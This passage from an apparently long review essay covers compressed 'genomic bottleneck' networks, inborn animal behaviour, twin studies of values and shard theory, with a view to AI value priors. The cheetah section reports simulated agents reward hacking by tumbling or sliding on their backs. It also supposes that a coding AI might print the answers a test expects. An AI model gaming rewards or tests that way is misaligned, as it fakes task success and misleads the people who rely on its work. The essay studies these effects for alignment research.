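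On CIFAR-10, the compressed networks started with higher accuracy but did not learn any faster from there. When Shuvaev and colleagues shifted the learning curves to line up at the same accuracy, the curves for the compressed and ordinary networks matched.

A head start can be enough for selection to favour it. In a simple model of survival, Shuvaev and colleagues multiply an animal's chance of being alive at each step by

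1 − β × (1 − c),

where c is the share of correct responses and β is how much mistakes matter. If β is 0.1, an animal that is right 94% of the time has a 0.6% risk of dying at the next step, and one that is right 10% of the time has a 9% risk. Over several dozen generations, animals with the inborn skill completely replace those that have to learn everything.

### Compression as a regulariser

A regulariser is anything in training that pushes a learner towards simpler solutions, usually in the hope that they will work better on new data. Shuvaev and colleagues expected the bottleneck to act as a regulariser, because a small genome has no room for the quirks of a particular dataset and so should keep what is generally useful.

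Their first test failed. They used the genome from the handwritten digits to start a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothes and shoes in the same format. The network learned slightly more slowly than one with random weights, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that both tasks are too simple to require any general knowledge of images.

Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers went better. A network with random weights needed about 20 passes through the training images to learn the house numbers. Copying all the weights from a trained CIFAR-10 network cut this to one pass, and generating them from the genome, which was 92 times smaller, worked just as well. The genome had evidently kept what made the weights useful for the new task.

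The genome had a real advantage only when the experimenters transferred the lowest layers and left the rest random. When they transferred only the first layer, the network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes using the genome and 4.8 using copied weights. Transferring only the last two layers was worse than starting from scratch. Early layers tend to detect features that many pictures share, while the last layers are specific to the old task's categories, and compressing them did not make them more general.

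### Reward hacking in a simulated cheetah

The experiment most relevant to values used HalfCheetah, the simulated runner with one front leg and one back leg, which is rewarded for speed and penalised for force. Its network has 6,092 weights, receives the positions, angles and speeds of the joints, and controls the force at each of six hinges.

Agents that started from random weights sometimes learned to run, but more often they tumbled along on their heads or flipped over and slid on their backs. These gaits often earned about as much reward as running. This is reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. Agents that started from a genome 4.9 times smaller than the network instead ran conventionally from the first episode and earned nearly as much reward as fully trained agents.

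Shuvaev and colleagues then increased gravity by 50%. The compressed agents did badly at first but improved within several hundred episodes. Agents that inherited a full set of trained weights improved much more slowly. Shuvaev and colleagues think these agents' odd gaits did not suit the stronger gravity, so the agents had to unlearn them first.

If this is right, a bottleneck can influence which of several equally rewarded behaviours an agent ends up with, besides saving space. That is close to what a value prior would have to do. But the evidence is weak, because the result comes from one task and compression was only 4.9-fold, compared with a ratio of hundreds of thousands for a human brain.

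The learning curves also come from only four training runs. If ordinary training produced a normal gait half the time, four normal gaits in a row would happen by chance once in 16 attempts, and if it did so a quarter of the time, once in 256. The compressed agents had been through many rounds of training and regeneration, which might have discouraged odd gaits even without a small genome. Repeating the experiment with a g-network large enough to copy every weight would help separate the effect of those rounds from the effect of the small genome.

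Even a solid result would show only that compression favours behaviour with a short description, which is not always the behaviour people want. A regular running gait may well be simpler to encode than a lucky tumble. But for an AI that writes software, printing the answers a test expects can be simpler than solving the problem, so a bottleneck might encourage reward hacking.

### The shortcut that evolution lacks

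In Shuvaev and colleagues' method, what the p-network learns in one round goes into the genome for the next. This is Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that it is biologically unrealistic. They also used gradient descent for both the inner and the outer loop, whereas evolution does not use gradients.

They made both choices for efficiency, and they cite the Baldwin effect to argue that the net result is still similar to Darwinian evolution. If animals that learn a behaviour quickly survive more often, selection can favour animals that need to learn less and less of it, until the behaviour is inborn. It then looks as if the animals had inherited what their ancestors learned.

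Midler and Vazquez describe the earlier compression work as Lamarckian, and they designed their own experiment to avoid Lamarckian inheritance. Their networks gained no inborn skill on the matching task or on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving platform. After 2,000 generations, the networks kept the pole up for about 5 steps out of 1,000, no better than untrained networks. Even so, their choices between left and right agreed with those of successful networks more often than expected by chance. Shuvaev and colleagues had found the reverse on CIFAR-10, where their networks had a head start but did not learn faster.

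Inborn skill can also evolve without Lamarckian inheritance. Midler and Vazquez ran a standard genetic algorithm, which selects networks by how well they perform without training, and its networks balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps. Selecting networks for their performance after practice instead produced fast learners. In both cases the inheritance was as large as the network, so neither experiment shows whether selection alone could get the skill through a bottleneck.

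### Other small genomes

The g-network belongs to an older family of methods. HyperNEAT, which Kenneth Stanley, David D'Ambrosio and Jason Gauci published in 2009, evolves a small network that takes the positions of two neurons and outputs the weight between them. In 2016, David Ha, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le used gradient descent to train networks that generate the weights of other networks, which they called hypernetworks. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) groups both methods with the g-network as ways of implementing a genomic bottleneck.

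Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method can compress a network further than the hypernetwork method can. They say the hypernetwork method stores a short list of numbers for each neuron, so its description grows in proportion to the number of neurons, N, instead of log N. Even at one bit per neuron, describing a human brain would take 10¹¹ bits, about 17 times what the human genome can hold.

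*Complex computation from developmental priors* uses wiring rules closer to those of real neurons. Each neuron has a level of activity for each of several genes, and a table gives the strength of the interaction between each pair of genes. The weight from neuron i to neuron j is

W_ij = Σ X_ia × O_ab × X_jb, summed over all pairs of genes a and b,

where X_ia is the activity of gene a in neuron i and O_ab is the interaction between genes a and b. Storing the activity of every gene in every neuron takes a lot of space. For a one-layer digit classifier, this version needed half as many numbers as there were weights to get above 80% accuracy.

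The large saving came from arranging the neurons on a grid and making each gene's activity fade with distance from a central point. Three numbers, two for the position of the centre and one for the width, then describe each gene's activity across a whole layer, however many neurons it has. With these rules, a two-layer network scored over 80% on MNIST at about 4,000-fold compression, compared with the g-network's 79% at 1,038-fold.

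That comparison favours developmental rules, but in a control experiment an encoding based on a table of random numbers did about as well on the same two-layer network. Networks that classify handwritten digits are evidently easy to compress, so a high compression ratio on MNIST is weak evidence that a method resembles biology.

The developmental model avoids passing on learned weights, but it still uses gradients. At each training step, the program generates the weights, measures the error, adjusts only the wiring rules and discards the weights. The model also gives further evidence that compression can act as a regulariser. In one test, networks had to tell five handwritten characters apart after seeing one example of each. Networks compressed tenfold reached 90.5% accuracy, against 89.5% for ordinary networks. With further training, the ordinary networks got worse but the compressed ones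 did not. At 1,000-fold compression, accuracy was 83.2%.

Each of these genomes specifies one exact network, which an animal's genome does not. In *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), Lachi, Huang and colleagues made the network partly random. Their genome sorts neurons into types and stores an average weight and a spread for each pair of types. The program then draws each weight at random from the distribution for its pair. This is a working version of the table of cell types that would fit a human brain's wiring rules into 25 megabytes.

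On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the g-network outperformed the random draws at low compression but did worse at high compression. Performance suffered more on movement control, where the random genomes earned at best about 45% of an ordinary agent's reward on HalfCheetah and about 75% on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. These runs used as many types as there were neurons in a hidden layer, so the loss did not come from having too few types. Performance fell sharply at around 16 types.

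One genome also produced very different individuals. When Lachi and colleagues generated 100 Ants from the same genome and lengthened their legs, some controlled the new body far better than others. They also proved that such a group performs better on average than the single network with the average weights. If such a genome carried a value prior, the prior would be a tendency across individuals, and some would depart from it.

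Two papers from 2026 extend the method to recurrent networks, which have a memory because their activity feeds back into them. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, built networks from repeated modules of 20 to 80 neurons and used a g-network to generate the connections between modules. One task was to report whether the number of ones among the last n digits of a sequence was odd or even, for every n up to a limit that rose during training.

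The g-network needed orders of magnitude fewer adjustable numbers than direct training. With modules of fewer than 60 neurons, its networks also withstood random changes to their weights better than directly trained networks did. Their weights were more regular too. Even in modules of 80 neurons, at most seven underlying patterns were enough to reproduce the weights to 90% fidelity. But Hamidi and colleagues learn and store ten numbers for each neuron's position in a module, so their method loses the log N advantage. Some g-networks also took a long time to start learning, depending on their initial weights.

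*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) grows networks from a developmental genome and reports an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over random wiring. All synapses share one simple learning rule, and the grown wiring matters more to performance than the learning does. The comparison sample contained only 65 competent random networks. The experiment also did not include HyperNEAT, another compact encoding, so other such encodings might do just as well.

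### Inheriting a learning rule

A genome could also leave the weights to chance and specify only how they change. In Hebbian learning, the change in a connection depends on the activity of the two neurons it joins. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, evolved rules of the form

change in weight = η × (A × oᵢ × oⱼ + B × oᵢ + C × oⱼ + D),

where oᵢ and oⱼ are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons. The other five numbers are inherited and stay fixed for life. The weights are random at the start of each episode, and the rules alone have to turn them into a network that can drive a simulated car or walk on four legs. This works, and without passing on any learned weights. But every synapse has its own rule, so the inheritance is five times as large as the network.

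Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, suspected that giving each synapse its own learning rule simply encoded what that synapse should do. They expected fewer, shared rules to generalise better, but agents with shared rules learned almost nothing. None walked farther than a distance of 3, while agents with a rule per synapse averaged 928 and an ordinary fixed network averaged 1,545. A different optimiser raised the shared-rule result to 555.

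Palm and colleagues attribute the failure to the search rather than to the idea of sharing rules. It is hard to find good rules before knowing which synapses will use them, and hard to assign synapses to rules that don't work well yet. Their method also needed a table with an entry for every combination of synapse and rule, so the genome would not have been small even if the search had succeeded.

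Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, avoided the difficulty by starting with one rule per synapse and repeatedly merging similar ones. This reduced the number of rules from 12,288 to 384, and the number of parameters from 61,440 to 1,920. It also made the agents more robust on 30 unfamiliar robot bodies, but ordinary fixed-weight networks trained with added noise did as well.

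The figure of 1,920 also leaves out the list of which synapse follows which rule. Specifying one of 384 rules takes about 8.6 bits, so the list for 12,288 synapses takes about 105,000 bits, compared with about 61,000 bits for the rules themselves at 32 bits per number. A real genome would have to do without that list too, for instance by assigning rules to types of neuron.

Later work supports the claim that learning rules help when conditions change. *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks for Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Complex Animal-Inspired Robots* (2025) reports that a Hebbian network kept a robot walking despite leg damage and the loss of feedback from its own body.

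### Real genomes and language models

These experiments show that a short description can produce a skilled network with no training, so the size of the biological gap is no argument against inborn skill. The compression ratios they reached, at most a few thousand, are well below a brain's. But absolute size may matter more than the ratio. The MNIST genome of 1,973 numbers is about 63,000 bits at 32 bits per number, and the human genome could hold about 95,000 genomes of that size. No one yet knows how long a description a newborn animal's skills require.

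A real genome also does more than set the starting weights. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes it as holding both inborn priors and the mechanisms an animal uses to learn throughout life. The g-network encodes only the starting weights, while the evolved Hebbian rules specify only how the network learns. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest optimising the two together as a next step.

None of these experiments used a language model, which probably would not compress in the same way. A 322-fold compression of Llama 3 70B would leave about 217 million numbers. At 3.6 bits each, they could hold about 100 megabytes, compared with 32 gigabytes for the full model. Most of the facts the model had memorised would be lost, because a list of unrelated facts cannot be compressed much. General habits, such as admitting uncertainty or agreeing with whatever the user says, might survive because one rule could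 cover many conversations, but this would need to be tested.

Fine-tuning normally involves no bottleneck of this kind. The model keeps its bad behaviors along with its useful ones, as the slower cheetahs did when gravity increased. Adapters come closest to a bottleneck, but they limit only what fine-tuning can add, and the pretrained weights are all kept.

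## What animals and people show about inborn behaviour and values

Nobody can yet identify a skill or a preference by reading a genome. Biologists instead control what a young animal experiences and watch which behaviours appear regardless. They can't do this with people, so they compare relatives.

### Burrows that survive fostering

The oldfield mouse lives in open fields in the south-eastern United States, where it has little cover from predators. It digs a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber, and a second tunnel that stops just below the surface, so it can break out if a snake comes in through the entrance. Its closest relative, the prairie deer mouse, digs only a short tunnel to a nest.

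Weber and Hoekstra (2009), in *The evolution of burrowing behaviour in deer mice (genus Peromyscus)*, put 73 mice of seven species into large boxes of soil for two nights at a time, then filled the burrows with foam and measured the casts. The mice dug like their wild relatives, even though they came from laboratory lines that had lived in cages for more than a decade (58 years for the prairie deer mouse). The oldfield mice's longest burrows averaged 42 cm, compared with 12 to 14 cm for the prairie deer mouse and two other species. Two species never made a burrow.

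A pup might still learn something from its parents. In *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*, Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017) tested this by swapping pups between the two species.

| Young mice | Raised by their own species | Raised by the other species |
|---|---|---|
| Oldfield mice that dug an escape tunnel | 22 of 53 | 8 of 16 |
| Prairie deer mice that dug a burrow (from day 27) | 5 of 20 | 4 of 14 |

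Fostering made no detectable difference, and no prairie deer mouse dug an escape tunnel, whichever species raised it. Oldfield mice also dug earlier. One dug a complete burrow at 17 days, a week before the usual age of weaning, while no prairie deer mouse dug one before 27 days. General vigour can't explain this difference, because prairie deer mice are bigger, develop faster in other respects and ran farther on an exercise wheel.

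Metz and colleagues point out that fostering happens after birth, so it can't exclude an influence from the womb. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013) crossed a prairie deer mouse mother with an oldfield mouse father. All the hybrids they tested dug escape tunnels, and their entrance tunnels were about as long as their father's, although they had developed in the womb of a species that digs neither escape tunnels nor long entrance tunnels.

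Weber and colleagues then crossed the hybrids back to prairie deer mice and tested 272 offspring, each with a different mix of the two species' genes. Three regions of the genome each added about 3 cm to the entrance tunnel, and together they explained about 15% of the variation in its length. A region on a fourth chromosome made an escape tunnel more likely. Some offspring dug long burrows with no escape tunnel, and others dug short burrows with one, so evolution can adjust the two features separately.

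These few regions explain part of a difference in burrowing between two species that share most of what they need to dig. They don't show how much information it takes to specify burrowing itself, which could be far more.

### Wanting to dig and knowing how

A longer burrow could come from a stronger urge to dig or from better technique, and only the urge resembles a value. Metz and colleagues suspected that the urge was responsible. In their own crosses, one genome region affected both how early young mice began to burrow and how far they dug as adults, which would make sense if the region changed a lifelong drive to dig.

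In *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution*, Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues (2023) used repeated breeding to move one region, less than 0.5% of the genome, from oldfield mice into prairie deer mice. This lengthened the average burrow from 11.0 to 13.6 cm. When filmed in a transparent tube, the altered mice started digging no sooner and spent no more time at it than unaltered mice, but they kicked sand out with their hind legs more often. These kicks made up nearly 8% of their digging movements, compared with about 4% in unaltered mice.

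So this region changes digging technique. But pure oldfield mice also start digging sooner than prairie deer mice and dig for longer, which suggests a stronger drive to dig, with a separate genetic basis that the experiment did not locate.

Some differences between wild populations are not inherited. Island and mainland deer mice differ in aggression, but Hoekstra and Robinson (2022) report in *Behavioral genetics and genomics* that the difference disappeared when researchers raised the offspring of both in the same laboratory. The effect of upbringing on mate preference varies between species. According to Harvard Magazine's *Sexual imprinting and speciation in deer mice*, cotton mice raised by white-footed mice later mate with their foster species, whereas female white-footed mice prefer their own species whoever raised them.

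### Shadows overhead

Fear of a diving bird is more like a value than tunnel length is. In the standard test, which *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* credits to Yilmaz and Meister, a dark disk expands rapidly on a screen above the animal. Laboratory mice respond by running or freezing. They can react within a quarter of a second, according to *The neural circuits of innate fear*, which leaves little time for elaborate processing.

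Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, gave this test to laboratory-born oldfield and prairie deer mice. When the disk was only moderately dark, 24 of 25 prairie deer mice fled, but only 6 of 28 oldfield mice did. Most of the other oldfield mice froze, which may be safer in a field with nowhere to hide. When the disk was fully dark, most animals of both species fled, though oldfield mice usually froze first. The two species differed in a similar way when they heard an alarming sound. Both species can freeze or flee, but oldfield mice need a threat roughly twice as strong before they switch from freezing to fleeing.

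The difference lies deep in the brain. Neurons that receive signals from the eyes were equally sensitive to contrast in the two species. When the experimenters used light to activate neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that helps trigger escape, prairie deer mice sped up and oldfield mice did not. Suppressing activity in the same region made prairie deer mice flee as late as oldfield mice.

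Hoekstra, a co-author, says in VIB's *Scientists discover brain switch that controls freeze-or-flight survival instincts* (2025) that natural selection often adjusts existing circuits instead of building new ones. This suits a small genome, because once a species has the escape circuit, changing its threshold might take very few bits. The trigger is also crude. An expanding dark disk on a screen is enough, so the mouse doesn't need a concept of a hawk.

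### Experience before birth

In 1953 the psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked calling a behaviour innate because an animal does it without being taught. He argued that an isolation experiment shows only that the behaviour doesn't need whatever the experimenter removed. It doesn't show how the behaviour develops, and an animal raised alone can still learn from its own body.

Lehrman's main example was pecking in newly hatched chicks, which looks like a clear case of instinct. The psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo had made windows in eggs and watched the embryos. At about three days, the beating heart pushes the head up and down. A day or so later, the embryo bends its head when something touches it. At around eight or nine days, the beak opens and closes as the head nods, fluid enters, and the embryo swallows. By hatching, the chick has practised most of the movements that make up a peck.

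Kuo saw these movements occur in order but didn't show that the early ones cause the later ones. In the 1960s Viktor Hamburger and colleagues cut off sensory input to the legs of chick embryos, and the legs still moved about as much as usual for most of the time in the egg. Embryos evidently don't need to feel a push to start moving.

Other experiments support Lehrman. Mallard ducklings normally prefer a mallard mother's call to a chicken's, even if they hatch in an incubator. When Gilbert Gottlieb silenced embryos before they could call and kept them from hearing other ducklings, the preference became unreliable. Here the genome seems to rely on ducklings hearing their own calls, which nearly all of them do in the wild.

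*Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity* (Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert, 2024) reports one of the strictest tests of Lehrman's view. Young zebrafish follow moving stripes, which keeps them in place in a current. Raising the fish in darkness had no effect on this skill. The researchers then raised fish in an anaesthetic that blocks nerve impulses, so they could not see, move or practise, and their neurons could not shape one another by firing. After the drug washed out, the fish swam and chose the correct direction 75% to 90% of the time. Recordings showed neurons already tuned to the direction of motion.

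This rules out learning as the source of that circuit, but it is weaker evidence about mammals. A zebrafish larva has only around 100,000 neurons, so its genome could in principle list most of their connections, and it may face hardly any genomic bottleneck.

### Faces

Human babies get visual experience only after birth. In 1991, Mark Johnson and colleagues tested babies within about an hour of birth and found that they turned their eyes and heads farther to follow a simple face-like pattern than a scrambled one. Their preference may be for something cruder than a face, however. Macchi Cassia, Turati and Simion (2004) found that newborns did not look longer at a real face than at a scrambled one with more of its features in the upper half.

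Evidence from monkeys conflicts on whether a preference for faces is inborn. Zador cites a 2008 experiment in which Yoichi Sugita had caretakers wear masks so that the monkeys they raised never saw a face. The monkeys still preferred faces when first shown them. In 2017 Arcaro, Livingstone and colleagues also raised monkeys without faces, but these monkeys did not look preferentially at faces. They also did not develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces, though they did develop patches for other categories. Both experiments used few animals, so neither is conclusive. But if the face patches need experience, then genes supply at most a tendency to look at certain patterns, and the patches develop from what the monkey sees.

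Zador describes such cases as an inborn scaffold that learning fills with particular faces. The disputed point is how much detail the scaffold contains.

### Raising chicks and networks on the same views

Researchers can test how much must be built in by giving a learner with little built in the same experience as an animal. Justin Wood's laboratory does this with newly hatched chicks, which see well and walk within a day. The chicks live in a box with screens for walls, and the only object they see is a virtual one.

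In 2013 Wood showed chicks an object that turned through only 60 degrees. Chicks grow attached to the first conspicuous object they see, so he could test whether they recognised it by offering a choice between it and an unfamiliar one. In their second week, the chicks recognised the object from new angles. Wood concluded that powerful machinery for recognising objects is an inherent feature of the newborn brain.

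A later experiment from the same laboratory weakens that conclusion. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Pandey, Wood and Wood rebuilt the boxes in a video-game engine and recorded what a chick moving around inside would see. They used these images to train transformers, the general-purpose type of network behind most language models, adapted here for pictures. The networks started from random weights and learned without labels, by treating images seen close together in time as probably showing the same thing. They too could support recognition from new angles.

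The recognition that looked inborn in 2013 may therefore need only a general learning rule and a stream of images, which take much less information to specify than a set of inborn object detectors. This does not show that chicks learn this way. The networks also had some help, because the experimenters added a classifier trained with labels to read out what each network had learned, while the chicks had to act on what they saw.

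*A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for View-Invariant Object Recognition* (2023), also from Wood's laboratory, removed that advantage. Its artificial agents moved around a virtual box and learned from a built-in reward for curiosity. They came to prefer the object they grew up with, much as chicks do, but tended to recognise it only from familiar angles. Nearly all the chicks did better. The agents still lack something that chicks have, though it could be a better learning rule or way of exploring rather than knowledge about objects.

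### What twin studies measure

Researchers can't raise children in isolation, so research on human values depends heavily on twins. Identical twins inherit the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If the twins in each pair grow up together, any extra similarity between identical twins is a sign of genetic influence.

Suppose that differences in people's religiosity come partly from genes (a share G), partly from the family environment that twins have in common (F), and otherwise from individual experience and errors of measurement. Then the expected correlations between twins are

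identical twins: G + F

fraternal twins: G/2 + F

and subtracting one from the other gives

G = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation).

If the correlations are 0.6 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins, then G is 0.4 and F is 0.2. G is the heritability, the share of the variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences. The method assumes that identical twins don't have more similar upbringings than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait, and that parents are no more alike than random couples. Spouses often share their politics, which makes fraternal twins genetically more alike than the formula assumes, so the formula understates G and overstates F.

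Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues (2015) found an average heritability of 49% across 17,804 traits in 2,748 publications. Values are also partly heritable. Hatemi and colleagues (2014) reported that older studies attributed 30% to 60% of the variation in social and political attitudes to genes. In their own combined sample of more than 12,000 twin pairs from five democracies, they found genetic influence on every measure of ideology except a question that used the words "Left–Right". They also searched the genome for individual variants linked to ideology, but none passed the statistical threshold, which suggests that many genes each have a tiny effect.

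Koenig and colleagues (2005) estimated that the heritability of religiosity rose from 12% in adolescence to 44% in adulthood, while the influence of the shared family environment fell from 56% to 18%. The sample was fairly small, and the men in it recalled how religious they had been when young.

Parents keep some influence, though. Willoughby and colleagues (2021) compared 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were by then over 30. Parents had influenced most of the seven attitudes measured through both genes and upbringing. Genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism, and upbringing for political orientation and egalitarianism.

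### Miller's argument

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that findings like these refute shard theory, which is popular among AI safety researchers. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who had proposed the theory that year, held that people learn their values. In their account, the genome supplies simple reward circuits, most of the brain's detailed wiring starts out random, and experience of reward builds the many habits of wanting particular things in particular situations that make up an adult's values.

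Miller called this a version of the blank slate and gave several reasons for rejecting it. Even abstract political and religious values are heritable, and growing up in the same family explains less than most people expect. Heritability also often rises with age, when it should fall if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and upbringing did the rest. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Some values, such as those about sex and parenting, emerge only at the relevant stage of life. Genetic differences affect the older brain regions that handle reward, but they also affect the wiring of the cortex, where learning should dominate according to shard theory.

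He added that it doesn't matter if nobody can imagine how genes would encode a fear of death. Nobody can say in detail how genes encode a hand either, and hands still evolved through selection of the variants that worked.

### How learned values can be heritable

Miller's evidence refutes the view that everyone starts with the same rewards and differs only through upbringing, but Pope and Turner replied that they had never held that view. Pope guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. Shard theory is about how genes exert that influence.

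Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable even though humans did not evolve to do algebra. Genes presumably affect it through something more general, such as how well certain brain regions learn. Others in the debate pointed to the brain's counterparts of hyperparameters, such as the strength of curiosity or the age at which a region becomes less changeable. Small inherited differences in settings like these could lead to large differences in what people come to care about.

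Rewards can vary as well. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked readers to imagine a child whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but who has never come across any. She will not be authoritarian as a child, but by adulthood she will have met many people and arguments and had time to find the ones that suit her. On this account, heritability should rise with age because people need time to discover what they find rewarding. Byrnes also accepts that genes change the rewards themselves during life, as at puberty, and that they fix the large-scale layout of the cortex, which is comparable to the layout a convolutional network has before training.

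These replies show that a trait can be heritable without its content being inborn. A twin study would give the same result whether genes installed a political attitude directly or made people more easily frightened and therefore more attracted to some policies. It would also count as genetic the effects of genes that pass through other people. If a society kept red-haired children out of school, illiteracy would be heritable there because red hair is heritable.

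Heritability is also limited evidence for either side, because it measures differences between individuals, not what they have in common. If every oldfield mouse carried the same genes for digging an escape tunnel, any differences in digging one would come from the environment, so the heritability of the behaviour within the species would be zero even though it was inborn. Similarly, fondness for one's own children might be almost entirely due to genes but barely heritable, if nearly everyone has the genes for it.

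Culture can likewise shape a value without showing up in twin-study estimates. Most twin studies compare people within one country, so they miss influences that affect everyone there alike. On religion, D'Onofrio, Eaves and colleagues (1999) concluded that culture mainly determines which denomination people belong to, while genes moderately influence their religious attitudes and practices.

### Telling the two readings apart

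If genes install a value directly, it should develop even without the rewards that could teach it. A rare inborn inability to feel pain comes close to testing this. Children with the condition often bite their tongues and burn their hands, and their parents have to teach them to avoid injury. In this case, at least, it appears that genes provide the ability to feel pain and that much of the caution is learned.

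Evidence from adoption across cultures would help in a similar way. If people inherit settings, adoptees should take the content of their values from the new culture but resemble their biological relatives in how strongly they hold those values or how readily they change them. If values are directly installed, adoptees should also resemble their biological relatives in what they value.

Genetic data can also test whether a variant affects political attitudes directly or through curiosity. If it works through curiosity, it should predict curiosity at least as well as it predicts political attitudes, and it should favour different opinions in countries where different opinions are novel. If it acts directly, it should favour the same opinion everywhere. Hoekstra and Robinson note that links between human genes and behaviour depend heavily on the population studied. This is only weak evidence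 for the indirect effect, because the genetic markers researchers use can also be less accurate in one population than in another.

The most direct evidence would come from experiments like the one that moved a single piece of DNA between species of mice. Without film of the mice digging, researchers could easily have mistaken longer burrows for evidence of a stronger urge to dig. Studies of human values mostly have only questionnaire answers, which, like the burrows, are end results that could have more than one cause. To choose between the interpretations, researchers would need to follow children from an early age, measure what they find rewarding before they have opinions, and test whether those measurements account for the genetic influence on their later opinions.

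## How a small genome could give a brain its values

If genes push people towards particular values, DNA must somehow shape what people desire. For simple desires, it is easy to imagine how. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever gave the example of food that smells good. A smell is a chemical, and the nose has receptors for it. Genes could connect those receptors to neurons that release dopamine, a signalling chemical involved in reward, and the animal would then go after the smell.

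It is harder to explain why people care about their standing with others. No sense organ detects social standing, so a brain has to work it out from faces, tones of voice, memories of who did what, and a lot of knowledge about the local society. Sutskever felt sure that this concern is inborn, since even people with serious mental and emotional problems tend to have it, and he thought it evolved fairly recently. But he knew of no good hypothesis for how evolution produced it.

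### The problem of address

Sutskever's puzzle is separate from the genomic bottleneck, because a larger genome would not solve it. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes 37 bits, so a genome could specify a thousand neurons in less than 5 kilobytes. But no neuron represents social standing until the brain has learned what social standing is, and which neurons then represent it depends on how the learning went.

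More DNA would help only if it could encode the whole concept in advance, giving the reward a fixed place to attach. That might work for a crude concept. But people today who care about their standing care about exam results and follower counts, which did not exist when their genes evolved.

Turner, one of the two originators of shard theory, had made a general argument of this kind in 2022. It runs roughly as follows:

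1. The cortex learns most of its concepts during life.
2. A concept such as death therefore forms at a place, and in a form, that is unpredictable before the learning happens.
3. To attach an inborn reaction to the concept, genes would have to build a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death and stays quiet otherwise. Such a circuit needs a predictable place to connect to.
4. Signals from the senses do arrive at predictable places, so genes can attach reactions to them.
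5. Genes can therefore make a baby's face rewarding to look at, but they can't directly make people afraid of death.

Turner applied the same reasoning to thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner, seeking power, and whether somebody has higher status. He accepted that genes help shape all of these indirectly, by setting up the brain that learns them. He claimed only that no inborn circuit detects them.

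He arrived at this by thinking about AI. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees. They expect it to learn a concept of trees, but before training they can't write a program that will find the concept inside the network and count how many trees the AI believes there are. Turner saw evolution as being in the same position, and he concluded that at least one of three things must be true:

- The address problem is solvable for AI, and evolution solved it for brains.
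- Evolution solved it in a way that engineers can't copy.
- Genes can't directly reach the vast majority of interesting human concepts.

Turner favoured the last. He thought either the first or the last would be very useful to know for AI safety. If evolution produced people who care about one another without locating the concept of a person, engineers might do something similar.

One of Turner's readers supported the premise about learning with a 1966 experiment on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Segall and colleagues tested people in 16 societies. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers in the Kalahari were not fooled. If experience affects even the judgement of length, it presumably affects the concept of status too. However, Turner's argument also depends on concepts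 forming in different places in different people's brains, which the experiment doesn't show.

### Fixed places in the cortex

Sutskever suggested, and then rejected, the idea that genes might attach a reward to a location in the brain, so that people would care about whatever the neurons there came to represent. The idea relies on brain regions lying in roughly the same places in most people. These regions form because neurons in the cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, so neurons that do the same job, such as processing speech, end up together.

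People born blind are a problem for this idea, because other senses take over the part of their cortex that normally handles vision. Turner had already used their case against a more flexible version, in which the concept of a person forms at a reliable position relative to simpler visual concepts, such as edges and shapes. In someone born blind, the concept would not be at that position, so a circuit that relied on finding it there would fail. Blind people would then lack whatever concern for others the circuit normally produces, but they show no sign of lacking it.

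Patel also brought up blind people, and Sutskever replied with what he considered an even stronger case. Some children have half of their brain surgically removed, and all the usual regions then develop in the remaining half. This is less decisive than it sounds, because the two halves of the brain are rough mirror images, so a coordinate in one half could have a counterpart in the other. To refute the idea, researchers would need to find a region that had moved and show that the desire supposedly attached to it had survived. Sutskever named no study that did both.

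A bigger obstacle is that coordinates are imprecise. At best, a coordinate picks out a region, which contains neurons for a great many concepts. What a region represents also depends on experience. The monkeys raised without seeing faces, for example, never developed face patches. Location could narrow the search for a concept, but the genome would need some other way to identify the concept's neurons within the region.

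Turner acknowledged that a fixed location was only one way to build such a detector and that evolution had had many chances to produce one. He first put the chance that genes directly reach several interesting kinds of thought at under 4%. He raised it to about 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3% in August 2022, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of instinct. Lehrman's chicks are an odd reason to lower it, because they suggest that a movement can develop through practice in the egg, which has little to do with whether genes can locate a learned concept.

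### Crude detectors that find better ones

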